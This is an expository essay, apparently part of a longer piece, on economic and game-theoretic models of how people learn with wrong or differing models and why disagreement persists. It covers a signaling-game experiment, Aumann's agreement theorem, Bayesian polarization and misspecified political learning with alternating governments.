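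A made-up example of a seller shows how modelling the others can backfire. When she sells q units, the price is 10 − q, and producing them costs her q²/2. If she assumes that her sales don't affect the price, she sells 5 units at a price of 5 and makes a profit of 12.5. Suppose instead she believes that each extra unit lowers the price by a fixed amount s. She never revises s, but she adjusts her estimate of the general price level until it fits the prices she sees. She then settles on selling 10/(2 + s) units.

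If she starts with the true value, s = 1, she earns about 16.7, the most she can. If she starts with s = 8, she sells one unit at a price of 9, exactly the price she expected, but earns only 8.5. She earns more than she would by ignoring her effect on the price if s is between 0 and 4, and less if s is above 4.

### An experiment with fixed and changing types

Dekel and colleagues also show that people can learn about an option they fear if they are sometimes sure to gain from it. Suppose some agents are "brave" and earn at least 1 by going in, so they always do. "Timid" agents earn 2 or −1 as before, depending on what another player does, and that player can't tell brave agents from timid ones. An agent who is brave in some periods and timid in others learns during her brave periods how the other player behaves, and can use that knowledge when she is timid. An agent who is timid for life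 may stay out for ever.

In *Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment*, Fudenberg and Vespa (2019) tested this prediction with students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each student played 120 rounds as either a sender or a receiver, and a computer matched senders with receivers at random in every round. Senders were Red or Blue with equal probability. A sender who chose Out got $15. If she chose In, the receiver picked a square or a triangle without knowing her colour. A Red sender then got $20 for a square and $16 for a triangle, so In was always better for her. A Blue sender got $18 for a square but only $5 for a triangle, so In paid her more on average only if receivers picked squares more than 10/13 (about 77%) of the time.

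Students knew their own payoffs but not those of the other role, and a sender saw the receiver's choice only after choosing In. Each student received the payoff from one randomly chosen round. In some sessions the computer drew a new colour for each sender in every round, and in others senders kept one colour throughout. The main comparison was between 45 senders whose colour was redrawn each round and 45 who were permanently Blue. From round 61, students could lock in their choices for the remaining rounds, which let Fudenberg and Vespa see who had stopped experimenting.

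By the last 20 rounds, all Red senders chose In and receivers picked squares more than 95% of the time, so In was clearly better on average for Blue senders too. They behaved as follows:

| Choices when Blue, last 20 rounds | New colour each round | Fixed colour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always In | 62.3% | 40.0% |
| Always Out | 33.3% | 48.9% |
| Some of each | 4.4% | 11.1% |

After adding 19 more senders with changing colours, Fudenberg and Vespa estimated that fixing colours made Blue senders choose In less often, by 17.8 percentage points (p = 0.007). In the first 20 rounds, Blue senders chose In at similar rates, 43% of the time when colours changed and 47% when they were fixed. In the last 20 rounds, they chose it 67% of the time when colours changed and 48% when they were fixed.

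Senders who stayed out may have done so because they had seen few of the receivers' choices. Permanently Blue senders who locked in Out had seen a median of 1.5 choices, compared with 51 for those who locked in In. Fudenberg and Vespa didn't ask the students what they believed, but based on average payoffs, a sender who stayed out must have underestimated the share of squares by at least 18 percentage points.

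Many of these senders gave up when staying out was nearly as good as going in. In the first 20 rounds of the fixed-colour sessions, receivers picked squares only about 80% of the time, which made In worth roughly $15.45 on average to a Blue sender. By the end, In was worth about $17.40, because receivers had learned that Red senders always chose it. The permanently Blue senders who had left early couldn't see this change, so an opinion that was almost right when they formed it became badly wrong without their noticing.

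Missing evidence doesn't explain every sender who chose Out. A third of the senders with changing colours also chose Out when Blue, even though they saw receivers' choices whenever they were Red. Fudenberg and Vespa wondered whether these senders had failed to connect those choices with what In would pay them when Blue. They calculated that payoff for the 19 additional senders, but this made no difference.

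Fudenberg and Vespa think dislike of risk explains at least some of these choices, and the figures make that plausible. Senders whose colour changed, and who locked in Out for when they were Blue, had seen an average of about 41 choices, six of them triangles. On that record, In would pay about $16.10 on average, but with a one-in-seven chance of only $5. So the gap of about 18 points is a better measure of the effect of missing evidence than the share of permanently Blue senders who stayed out, which was half.

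The fixed-colour sessions are probably closer to many situations outside the laboratory, because people usually can't change their personal characteristics. Fudenberg and Vespa give the example of a worker who thinks that a better-paid industry discriminates against people like her. She may never take a job there, and so never learn that she is wrong.

### What ends the disagreement

A patient pessimist might try the option just to learn how good it is. Suppose she puts the chance of a good result at 20%, and a single try would reveal the true chance. She expects to lose 0.4 on the try. Because she thinks the option is probably bad, she expects the knowledge to be worth only about 0.08 in each later period. The try is worthwhile only if she values a payoff in the next period at more than about 84% of the same payoff now. In reality, a single try reveals much less. One good result would raise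 her estimate only to one-third, which would leave her indifferent between trying again and staying out, so she would have to be even more patient.

*Learning and Equilibrium* reports that if players are sufficiently patient and expect to live long enough, their experiments rule out outcomes that aren't Nash equilibria. But even very patient players can keep wrong beliefs about situations that rarely arise. Fudenberg and Levine find that such beliefs can survive if they concern what would happen after two different players depart from their usual behaviour.

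For example, suppose drivers pay a toll because guards stop anyone who doesn't. The guards do this because they wrongly believe their supervisor would punish them for letting a driver through without paying. A driver who tests the guards learns that they do stop people. A guard could test the supervisor only when a driver refused to pay. That hardly ever happens, so the guard would have little use for what he learned.

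Suppose everyone experiments with probability 1/t in period t. A driver who passes every period can expect to make 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … experiments, a sum that grows without limit. A guard can experiment only in periods when a driver has done so, so his probability of experimenting in period t is 1/t². He can therefore expect to make at most about 1.6 experiments, however long he works.

Accidental moves can supply the same evidence as deliberate experiments if they keep happening. Fudenberg and Levine explain that when players make every possible move with at least some small, fixed probability, they eventually learn what follows from each one, including moves far from their usual path. This can take a long time. If a pessimist goes in by mistake in one period out of 100, she needs on average between four and five tries, and therefore more than 400 periods, before her estimate passes one-third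 and she changes her mind.

She would learn much faster by watching an optimist, since she could see four or five results in as many periods. When people can see one another's results, one chance experiment may be enough to teach a whole population. Fudenberg and Levine describe a model by Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson in which agents occasionally change their beliefs at random and try something new. Other agents sometimes see the results of every match played in a period and correct their beliefs, which can eventually change what everyone does.

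People can sometimes learn from others' choices without seeing the results. Suppose a supplier delivers to a market only if at least some stallholders trade there. A stallholder who has always stayed away sees the deliveries and infers that others like her are trading. She reasons that they must know what business is like and would have left if it were bad, so she goes too. Fudenberg and Kamada prove that this reasoning removes the disagreement in a game with the same structure. The reasoning works only if she knows what the others want and what they can see.

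Showing people the evidence they lack may not end their disagreement. Alesina, Stantcheva and Teso, in *Intergenerational Mobility and Preferences for Redistribution*, surveyed people in France, Italy, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States, and gave a randomly chosen group pessimistic information about social mobility. The information increased support for redistribution among left-wing respondents but not among right-wing ones. So at least some of the political disagreement that Piketty set out to explain would probably remain even if every family could see every other family's history.

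## Can groups read the same evidence differently for ever?

Groups that have seen the same evidence may still draw different conclusions. A famous theorem seems to rule this out for rational people who start with the same beliefs, but whether it does depends largely on how they come to share those beliefs and whether they know what the evidence means.

### Why people with a common prior can't agree to disagree

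Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A prior is the set of probabilities someone starts with, and a posterior is a probability revised after getting new information. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on.

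Suppose Ann and Bob both think a coin's probability of heads could be anything between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. Ann gets heads, so she puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds. Bob gets tails and puts it at one-third. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one-half.

If Ann had instead seen three heads in four tosses and Bob one head in four, they would have announced the same two numbers. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, they may not agree straight away. But if they keep revising their estimates and announcing the new ones, Aumann's result implies that they will eventually agree.

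The proof starts from everything that is common knowledge between Ann and Bob, which narrows the world down to a set of possibilities. Ann's private information divides this set into pieces. Her posterior must be the same on every piece, since otherwise Bob couldn't be sure of it, so it is also the average over the whole set. The same is true of Bob's posterior. Because they share a prior, this average is the same for both of them, so their posteriors are equal.

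Two people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. In an example adapted from Aumann, someone draws one of four cards numbered 1 to 4, and Ann and Bob each estimate the chance that it is either the 1 or the 4. Ann learns only whether the card is in the lower or the upper pair, and Bob learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1. Ann puts the chance at one-half, Bob puts it at one-third, and each can work out the other's number. But Bob thinks the card might be the 3, in which case Ann couldn't rule out the 4 and so wouldn't know his number. If the card were the 3 and Bob announced "one-third", Ann would learn that it wasn't the 4 and would answer "zero". When she instead answers "still one-half", Bob rules out the 3 and moves to one-half.

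The theorem therefore implies that people who share a prior and talk openly cannot disagree for ever. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily, which might count against the idea that everyone has the same prior. But he thought this evidence inconclusive, since people may suspect each other of systematic errors. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, points out that the proof also requires common knowledge that both people start from that prior and update by conditioning on what they learn.

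### One record, two readings

Economists usually justify assuming a common prior by saying that people with long shared experience will have come to agree. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) found this justification weak in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*. In their model, two people see the same endless series of public signals but aren't sure how informative the signals are.

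Suppose a product is either good (state A) or bad (state B), and Ann and Bob read an endless series of reviews, each favourable or unfavourable. In the standard theory, they know what share of reviews will be favourable in each state, say 70% if the product is good and 30% if it is bad. If 60 of the first 100 reviews are favourable, the odds that the product is good rise by a factor of about 23 million, so Ann and Bob soon agree that it is good. But they keep forecasting that 70% of future reviews will be favourable, even if the share stays at 60% for ever. Acemoglu and colleagues find this unappealing, and assume instead that people consider every long-run share possible in both states.

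Let π be the prior probability that someone gives to state A. If the state is A, she thinks the long-run share p of favourable reviews has density f_A(p), and if it is B, she thinks it has density f_B(p). After n reviews, of which r are favourable, the record is more probable under B than under A by a factor of

∫ pʳ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ʳ f_B(p) dp / ∫ pʳ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ʳ f_A(p) dp.

As n grows, the term pʳ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ʳ becomes a narrow spike at the observed share, ρ. The spike is the same in both integrals and cancels, so the factor approaches R(ρ) = f_B(ρ)/f_A(ρ). By Bayes' rule, the probability of state A approaches

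1 / [1 + ((1 − π)/π) × R(ρ)].

The number of reviews has dropped out of the formula. More reviews tell the reader exactly what ρ is, but not what it means.

Ann thinks a good product has an 80% chance of getting between 50% and 90% favourable reviews, and a bad one has a 65% chance of getting less than 30%. Bob suspects that sellers write some of the reviews themselves. He thinks a bad product has an 80% chance of getting between 30% and 70% favourable reviews, and a good one has a 65% chance of getting more than 70%. Both spread the rest of their probability evenly over all other shares of favourable reviews, and both start with even odds that the product is good.

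Suppose 60% of reviews turn out to be favourable. For Ann, the density at 60% is 0.8/0.4 = 2 if the product is good and 0.35/0.7 = 0.5 if it is bad, so R is 1/4 and her belief that it is good approaches 80%. For Bob the two densities are swapped, so R is 4 and his belief approaches 20%. A single favourable review raised both their beliefs, Ann's to 66% and Bob's to 57%, but they disagree about what a 60% share means, and more reviews will not resolve that disagreement.

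Ann and Bob still make the same forecast for the next review. Both have concluded that 60% of reviews will be favourable in the long run, whether the product is good or bad, so both give the next review a 0.6 probability of being favourable. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on merging applies here because both consider the same records possible, but it guarantees agreement only about future reviews. The two groups watching a fair coin, by contrast, disagreed about the next toss. Ann and Bob could never bet against each other on a review, but they could bet on whether the product will break. As Acemoglu and colleagues point out, people usually care about something like whether the product will break. For example, an economist who studies estimates of a policy's effect wants to know what the policy will do, not what the next estimate will be.

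### How little doubt it takes

Ann and Bob had quite different ideas about reviews. But two people can end up with clearly different beliefs even when they almost agree about how reviews work and are almost certain of it. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this can happen however small their doubt is.

Suppose Ann is 99% sure that between 69.5% and 70.5% of reviews match the product's true quality, and Bob is 99% sure that between 71.5% and 72.5% do. Each leaves a 1% chance that reviews carry no information, in which case any share of favourable reviews is equally likely. Ann initially puts the chance that the product is good at one-third, and Bob at two-thirds. If 70% of reviews are favourable, Ann becomes almost certain that the product is good. Bob didn't expect 70% whether the product was good or bad, so he concludes that the reviews carry no information and stays at two-thirds. If 72%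 are favourable, Bob becomes almost certain that the product is good and Ann stays at one-third. Before reading any reviews, each is 99% sure that they will learn the truth and the other won't.

This example is artificial, because nobody treats 70% as conclusive and 71% as worthless. If doubts vary more smoothly, whether people end up agreeing depends on how fast the probability density falls as the share moves away from what they expected. Suppose Ann expects 70% for a good product and 30% for a bad one, while Bob expects 80% and 20%, and the share turns out to be 70%. If Bob's doubt follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, 70% is 2 standard deviations from what he expected of a good product and 10 from what he expected of a bad one. That favours "good" by more than 10²⁰ to 1, so he agrees with Ann.

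If Bob's density instead falls with the square of the distance, the evidence favours "good" by only (50/10)², or 25 to 1, and this ratio stays the same as his doubt shrinks towards zero. Starting from even odds, Bob ends at 96% while Ann approaches certainty. If Ann had expected 60% and Bob 90%, and the share was 60%, Bob would end at about 74%. With fat-tailed doubt, some disagreement always remains, but it is large only if the two expected quite different things. Acemoglu and colleagues explain that such doubt may be common because someone who assumes a normal distribution but isn't sure of its spread in effect has a distribution with fat tails.

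Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when doubt is small enough, this kind of disagreement appears only after a long period in which beliefs stay close, because early on there are too few observations to tell a share of 70% from one of 72%. This period can still be short. In a version of the example with Ann and Bob's priors, where the doubt and the width of the expected range are both about one in a thousand, the expected gap starts to grow rapidly after about 30 observations and eventually approaches 5/9.

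People who expect to disagree even after seeing the same evidence may delay trade until it arrives. Suppose Bob owns an asset that will pay 1 in state A and nothing in state B. He thinks the chance of A is one-third, and Ann thinks it is two-thirds. She can make him an offer now or after they have both seen the evidence. If she expects them to agree later, she buys at once for 1/3 and expects to gain 1/3. But if she expects the evidence to show her the truth and leave Bob's view unchanged, she does better to wait. She thinks there is a two-thirds chance she will learn that the asset pays 1 and buy it from him for 1/3, so her expected gain is 4/9.

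### Moving in opposite directions

In the first review example, Ann and Bob began with the same belief and moved in opposite directions. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026) studies when Bayesians can do this. They can't if there is only one question and both people agree on how probable the evidence is under each answer. For a yes-or-no question, the evidence multiplies both people's odds by the same factor, so their beliefs can't move in opposite directions. Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff (2013) proved the result for any single question with a finite number of ordered answers. It doesn't apply to the reviews because they bear on two questions, the product's quality and the reliability of reviews.

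Danenberg shows that with two questions, people can move apart on both. Suppose two voters are unsure whether liberal or conservative policies are best on the economy and on immigration. The four combinations have these probabilities:

| Best policies | Liberal voter, before | Liberal voter, after | Conservative voter, before | Conservative voter, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal on both | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
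| One of each (two combinations) | 1/4 each | 0 | 1/4 each | 0 |
| Conservative on both | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |

Between "before" and "after", both voters learn that the right answers are either both liberal or both conservative, but not which. Even so, the liberal voter's confidence in liberal policy rises from 62.5% to 75% on each issue, and the conservative voter's falls from 37.5% to 25%. If no further evidence can distinguish these two combinations, the gap is permanent. Danenberg proves that, with two issues and two positions on each, this is essentially the only kind of public evidence that can permanently move people's beliefs apart on both issues.

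The table also shows a limit to this polarization, because both voters have become more confident that conservative policies are best on both issues, with the liberal voter moving from 1/8 to 1/4. Danenberg proves that a single signal can push people apart on joint questions as well as on each separate issue, but that an endless series of signals cannot keep them apart on both. A still stronger kind of divergence, covering every combination of issues that could count as "more conservative", is impossible even after one signal. Surveys usually cover one issue at a time, so they would detect only the kind of polarization that Bayesian learning allows.

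This makes it hard to infer irrationality from polls, but it doesn't show that real polarization arose this way. Danenberg cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 67% of Americans said partisans disagree over basic facts mainly because they interpret the same information differently. The survey recorded people's beliefs about the cause, which are weaker evidence than a measurement of the cause itself.

### Groups that consider different facts relevant

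People may also differ in which facts they think matter. One analyst may use company accounts to predict whether a share will rise while another uses price charts, and each may regard the other's data as irrelevant. In *Learning under Diverse World Views*, Mailath and Samuelson (2020) describe each person by the list of variables she considers. She knows the true frequency of the event being predicted for each combination of those variables, as if from unlimited data, and never considers that anything else could matter. People then announce their beliefs, revise them after hearing the others' announcements, and repeat.

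One of their examples can be told about the two analysts. Profits are high or low, the price trend is up or down, and the four combinations are equally likely. The share price rises with these probabilities:

| | Trend down | Trend up | Accounts analyst's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low profits | 7/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| High profits | 1/4 | 7/8 | 9/16 |
| Chart analyst's estimate | 9/16 | 1/2 | |

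Suppose profits are high and the trend is up. The accounts analyst says 9/16, the chart analyst says 1/2, and the correct answer given both facts is 7/8. Neither analyst changes their estimate after hearing the other's, because profits and the trend carry no information about each other. Averaging the estimates doesn't help, since the correct answer lies outside their range in all four cases. Mailath and Samuelson show that this problem is widespread when the relevant variables are split among people in this way. The group has all the information, but nobody in it knows how to combine it.

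People can still learn from someone whose reasoning they reject. If a president follows astrology, the accounts analyst should listen to astrologers, because their forecasts help predict policy. Mailath and Samuelson prove that two people's final beliefs will probably be close if their predictions are correlated closely enough or their lists of variables overlap enough. Two people also can't become certain of opposite answers, because each one's frequencies are correct for the variables they consider.

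Giving a colleague more information can make matters worse. Suppose a machine can fail only if its two parts come from different makers, and that such machines fail 30% of the time in cold weather and 90% in hot weather. An engineer knows all this but sees only who made the first part. A colleague, who thinks the first part is irrelevant, sees only who made the second. Because one maker's parts are used more in cold weather, he estimates a 30% chance of failure if the second part comes from one maker and 25% if it comes from the other. The engineer can therefore work out from his estimate who made the second part, and if the makers match, she knows the machine cannot fail.

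If the colleague also sees the weather, his estimate becomes 15% when it is cold and 45% when it is hot, whoever made the second part. The engineer then learns about the weather, which she also cares about, but no longer learns whether the makers match. Her estimate, which used to be exactly right whenever they matched, is now never right.

### Learning from other people's choices

So far the evidence has come from outside the group. But when people learn by watching one another's choices, their beliefs affect the evidence. Bohren and Hauser study a long line of people who each decide which of two states is true. Each person sees a private signal and the choices of everyone before her. People may misread signals or have wrong ideas about how others choose.

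Their criterion applies to each possible end point, where every group is certain of one state or the other. It compares how often people would actually make each choice there with what each group would predict in each state. The end point is stable if every group is certain of the state in which its predictions fit the actual choices better, as measured by a smaller KL divergence. With two groups, there are only four end points to check.

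For example, suppose restaurant R is better than restaurant L, and everyone gets a private tip that is right 70% of the time. Half the people simply follow their tips. The other half are observers, who also use the record of earlier choices. If the observers are certain that R is better, they all go there, and R gets 85% of all customers. If they are certain that L is better, R gets 35%. The outcome depends on how many people the observers think are following their own tips:

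| Observers' estimate of tip-followers | Predicted share for R when observers are sure of R (actual: 85%) | Predicted share for R when observers are sure of L (actual: 35%) | Beliefs that can last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (correct) | 85% if R is better, 65% if L is | 35% if R is better, 15% if L is | Only the true one |
| 100% | 70% if R is better, 30% if L is | 70% if R is better, 30% if L is | Either one |
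| 10% | 97% if R is better, 93% if L is | 7% if R is better, 3% if L is | Neither |

Observers who think that everyone follows a tip mistake imitation for independent evidence. If chance sends the first observers to L, the 35% share for R looks much more like 30% than like 70%, and the error lasts. Observers who think that almost everyone is imitating never settle. When they are all sure of R, they expect it to get at least 93% of customers, so 85% looks like evidence for L, but once they are all sure of L, 35% looks like evidence for R.

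Two groups of observers can stay opposed. Suppose 60% of people follow their tips, and the other 40% are split equally between two groups of observers who think that everyone follows a tip. The first group correctly believes that tips are right 70% of the time. The second thinks that R pays for publicity, so that 90% of tips favour R if it is better and 50% if it is worse. If R is better, and the first group goes to R and the second to L, R gets 62% of customers. The first group takes this as evidence for R, because 62% is closer to the 70% it expects if R is better than to the 30% it expects if L is. The second takes it as evidence for L, because 62% is closer to 50% than to 90%. Each group's own choices help to confirm its belief, since R's share would be only 42% if the first group went to L instead, and 82% if the second went to R.

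Groups that start with the same beliefs must also be able to reach a stable disagreement. Bohren and Hauser give a second condition for this, called maximal accessibility. Here, an early run in which about 60% of people choose R is enough to separate the groups. After a different early run, both groups could end up at R or both at L.

Bohren and Hauser also prove that people whose ideas are approximately correct almost surely learn the truth. This is consistent with the result that a tiny doubt can prevent agreement, because the people in their model have fixed views about how signals and choices arise, whereas Ann and Bob were learning how to read the reviews as well as whether the product was good. Their result also needs a supply of choices that always carry new information, such as those of the tip-followers. Bohren and Hauser note that other work has found learning to be fragile when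 such choices are missing, or when there are infinitely many possible states and people's actions are private.

### What conversation does to disagreement

People also pass on what they have heard. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2026) studies reports that travel along chains of people. Suppose a report says whether avocados are good or bad for cholesterol, and it has a 10% chance of being reversed at each step. After 20 steps, 50.6% of reports are favourable if avocados are good, and 49.4% if they are bad. Someone who knows the exact error rate can still find the answer by collecting enough reports.

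If people exaggerate very slightly, turning bad reports into good ones 10.3% of the time and good reports into bad ones 9.7% of the time, 50.9% of the reports that arrive are favourable even if avocados are bad. A listener who isn't sure which error rates are right can't tell exaggeration from good news. Jackson and colleagues prove that with any uncertainty about the relative error rates, the listener's belief returns to her prior as the chains get longer, no matter how many separate sources she hears from.

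Disagreement can last here even between people who reason perfectly and start with the same beliefs. A health scientist close to the original research learns the answer, while someone 20 steps away stays near her starting point. Aumann's theorem doesn't guarantee that they will agree, because any noise in their own conversation stops their beliefs from becoming common knowledge. The example's error rates are plausible, since Jackson and colleagues cite an online meme that people reposted more than 470,000 times, with about 11% of copies changed. The listener would learn more if she could tell how far each report had travelled, because she could then see how reports change along the way.

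When people read the same evidence differently, a natural remedy is to discuss how they read it. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) models people who share both their beliefs and their interpretations, meaning what they would expect to see if each hypothesis were true. Each person repeatedly averages her interpretation with those of the people she listens to. If the networks through which people share beliefs and interpretations are connected, all interpretations converge to one, shaped mainly by the most influential people. Everyone then comes to believe the hypothesis that best fits the data under that interpretation, but this hypothesis may be wrong.

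In the running example, 80% of people have had a vaccine but only 40% of severe cases are among the vaccinated, so the vaccine clearly works. Everyone expects the vaccinated share of severe cases to be 80% if the vaccine is useless. If it works, moderates expect 40% and perfectionists expect 5%. The true figure of 40% is closer to what perfectionists expect from a useless vaccine (a KL divergence of 0.38) than from a working one (0.56), so on their own they would reject the vaccine.

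If the two camps have equal influence and share only their beliefs, the average divergence from "it works" is 0.28, and everyone correctly concludes that the vaccine works. If they also share interpretations, and perfectionists have 90% of the influence over these, perhaps because they dominate social media, the common expectation for a working vaccine settles at about 6%. The divergence from "it works" rises to 0.47, and everyone, including the moderates, concludes that the vaccine is useless.

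Sharing interpretations can also correct a population's mistake. If perfectionists have the most influence when people exchange beliefs, and moderates have the most when they exchange interpretations, people would reject the vaccine unless they shared interpretations. But Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides prove that if everyone starts out reading her own data correctly, sharing interpretations can't improve learning, and can harm it if people see different data. Doctors at a hospital with mostly young patients and doctors at one with mostly old patients may each know what to expect from a working vaccine, and a compromise between their expectations would be wrong for both hospitals. These results assume that people revise their interpretations only by talking to each other, never by checking them against the data. Perfectionists who saw the figure stay at 40% for years might well reconsider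 what a working vaccine looks like.

How people make decisions may affect who influences whom. In *Learning Whom to Trust* (Bontemps and Banerjee, 2026), simulated agents repeatedly choose between two options with random rewards, and give more weight to others who seem confident. Agents are more confident when the evidence looks strong and they decide quickly, whether or not they are right. With little social influence, they learn slowly and often haven't agreed by the end of the simulation. Moderate influence helps them correct mistakes and agree on the better option. Strong influence can turn a few confident early mistakes into a lasting consensus on the worse option.

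Whether such a mistake spreads depends on how strongly the communities are linked. Bontemps and Banerjee analyse two equal communities whose agents are still nearly undecided. They calculate that the growth factor for a difference between the communities is 1 − 2Γ times the growth factor for a shift they share, where Γ measures how open each community is to the other. If influence is strong enough to multiply a shared shift by 1.5 in each round, a difference is multiplied by 1.35 when Γ is 0.05, so it grows too. When Γ is 0.4, the difference is multiplied by 0.3 and soon disappears. Weak links therefore protect a community from its neighbour's mistakes but also preserve disagreement. The calculation covers only the start of the process and the simulations run for a limited time, so neither can show that disagreement lasts for ever.

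### Does feedback correct people's models?

Almost all these results assume that people never question their own models. Mailath and Samuelson cite a study by Giacomini, Skreta and Turén of 75 professional forecasters, who predicted US inflation for each year from 2007 to 2014 and could update their predictions until the year ended. The forecasters seemed to revise their predictions roughly as Bayesians would, but with different models. They could see that others disagreed with them, but they kept to their models and went on disagreeing, though less so in crisis years.

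Mailath and Samuelson argue that people can't rely on feedback to settle which model is right, because there are infinitely many possible variables but only finite data. Someone can always attribute a surprising result to a factor that nobody recorded, and many different models will fit any record perfectly.

Suppose only 15% of projects succeed, and a test that predicts success or failure is right 80% of the time. The chance of success after a positive result is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.17), or about 41%. An investor who overlooks how rare success is might expect 80%. When more than half the projects that pass the test fail, she could conclude that she misread the test, but she could also blame bad management or a weak economy and keep her model.

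## What happens when the group in power produces the data that everyone learns from?

Unlike an investor who sees the results of projects she chose herself, voters often have to learn from policies that somebody else chose. The group in power decides what the government tries, and every group sees the result, so each group's time in office affects what its rivals believe. *Misspecified Politics and the Recurrence of Populism* (Levy, Razin and Young, 2022) shows that two groups can therefore take turns in power forever, even though they see the same record and one has a correctly specified model.

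### Two groups learn about crime

Levy and colleagues illustrate their model with crime. Everyone wants the country to be as safe as possible, and safety depends on two policies:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε.

Here y is safety, x₁ is the level of policing, x₂ is the level of social programmes such as youth services and education, β₁ and β₂ are their true effects, and ε is a random shock that averages zero. The "complex" group thinks both policies might work, while the "simple" group is certain that social programmes have no effect on crime.

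The group in power chooses x₁ and x₂, and the budget limits x₁² + x₂² to a fixed amount. For illustration, suppose this amount is 1, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 3. The best policy sets the two levels in proportion to their effects, at 0.8 and 0.6, which gives an average outcome of 5. The simple group would set policing at 1 and social programmes at 0, which gives an average of 4.

Both groups estimate the effects by ordinary least squares, which means choosing the values that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual outcomes. The complex group eventually learns the true effects, because officials never carry out a policy exactly as planned, and these small accidents show what each policy does. The simple group has only one number to estimate, the effect of policing, and its estimate is

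b = Σx₁y / Σx₁²,

where the sums run over all past periods.

Suppose the complex group governs for a long time. The simple group sees a policing level of 0.8 and an average outcome of 5, attributes the whole outcome to policing, and estimates its effect at 5/0.8 = 6.25. This estimate is too high by β₂ × (x₂/x₁), or 3 × 0.75 = 2.25, an error statisticians call omitted-variable bias. The bias is larger when the omitted policy works better or when the government uses more of it relative to policing. More data of the same kind don't reduce it.

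The simple group now thinks the government could raise the outcome from 5 to 6.25 by moving all the money into policing. It can think this without knowing that its rivals have a different model. Levy and colleagues suggest that it may see the social programmes as corruption or favours to special interests, as populist voters often do.

When the simple group governs, it spends nothing on social programmes, so they can't distort its estimate. It sees an average outcome of 4 at a policing level of 1, and its estimate falls towards the true value.

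### Why neither group can keep power

Levy and colleagues assume that the group with the stronger preference wins each election. They measure the strength of a group's preference by how much better the group expects its own policy to do than its rival's. They reason that voting takes time and effort, so if the groups are the same size, the one that sees more at stake will have the higher turnout.

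Once the complex group knows the true effects, it expects 5 from its own policy and 4 from its rival's, a difference of 1. The simple group expects b from its own policy and 0.8b from its rival's, a difference of 0.2b. The simple group wins when its difference is the larger one, which happens when b is above 5. If the complex group governed for ever, b would approach 6.25 and the simple group would win, but if the simple group governed for ever, b would approach 4 and it would lose.

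The table follows the example without random shocks, starting with ten periods of complex government and assuming that a tie leaves the incumbents in office:

| Who governs | For how long | Simple group's estimate at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complex group | 10 periods | 6.25 |
| Simple group | 9 periods | 4.94 |
| Complex group | 2 periods | 5.04 |
| Simple group | 1 period | 4.98 |
| Complex group | 1 period | 5.02 |

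The estimate settles at 5, but the government keeps changing because even tiny movements to either side of 5 switch which group governs. Levy and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any number of policies. Let τ be the square root of the ratio of the sum of all the squared effects to the sum of those for the policies that the simple group considers. In the long run, the simple group believes that each policy it considers is τ times as effective as it really is. If we ignore the small accidents in carrying out policy, the simple group governs for 1/(1 + τ) of the time.

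In the example τ is 5/4, so the simple group governs four periods in nine. If policing had an effect of 3 and social programmes an effect of 4, τ would be 5/3 and the simple group would govern three periods in eight. When the policies a group ignores matter more, it spends less time in power, but it always returns, and with more extreme policies. This is a Berk–Nash equilibrium with shared power, and it resembles the monopolist who could never settle on a price.

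Random shocks change how long each government lasts. A bad outcome hurts the incumbents' confidence more than the opposition's, because the incumbents' preferred policy has just failed. Levy and colleagues simulated a case in which both policies have an effect of 1. When the variance of the shocks was 0.01, the simple group's governments lasted 1.1 periods on average and the complex group's lasted 1.6. When the variance was 100, they lasted 25.5 and 37 periods, and nearly every change of government followed a bad shock. The simple group governed about 41% of the time in both cases.

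### What would end the alternation

The simple group keeps making the same mistakes. In the example, when it governs, it expects 5 and gets 4, and when its rivals govern, it expects 4 and sees 5. Levy and colleagues assume that the group never questions its model, and they suggest it may have no data on policies it considers irrelevant. This assumption is harder to accept here than for the worker who misunderstood her tax, because these errors change sign whenever the government changes, which voters can hardly miss.

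The simple group would also do better if its equation included an unknown constant, representing how safe the country would be without any policy. Under complex government, the simple group would learn from small chance variations in policing that its effect is 4. It would attribute the remaining 1.8 of the outcome to the constant, expect to gain only 0.8 by taking over, and stay in opposition. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that an unknown constant ends the cycle, but they find that the cycle returns if the budget varies. A larger budget raises policing and social programmes together, so the simple group again credits policing with the effects of both.

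A far-sighted complex government might also be able to stay in power. If it sets policing at 0.85 and social programmes at about 0.53, the average outcome is 4.98. The simple group's estimate then approaches 5.86, so it expects to gain 0.88 by taking over, while the complex group expects to lose 0.98 if that happens. The complex group could therefore govern for ever while giving up only 0.02 per period. Levy and colleagues didn't analyse this case in full, but they expected that a permanent complex government would have to bias its policies in this way. The models could also coexist without the groups alternating in power if politicians cared only about winning and tried to please the average voter, since both groups' beliefs would then influence every government's policy.

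The complex group's model must include every relevant policy that the simple group considers, but it doesn't have to be correct. If the two models have no policies in common, one group may govern forever. A group with a low opinion of its own policies might never care enough to win. Like the pessimists who always stay out, it would then never learn how well those policies work.

### When both groups act at once

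In many settings, people can act without first winning an election, and everyone's actions affect the data at the same time. *A multi-agent model of misspecified learning with overconfidence* (Ba and Gindin, 2023) studies two people who overestimate their own ability and never revise that opinion. When results are worse than they expect, they blame something other than their ability, such as the quality of a shared project.

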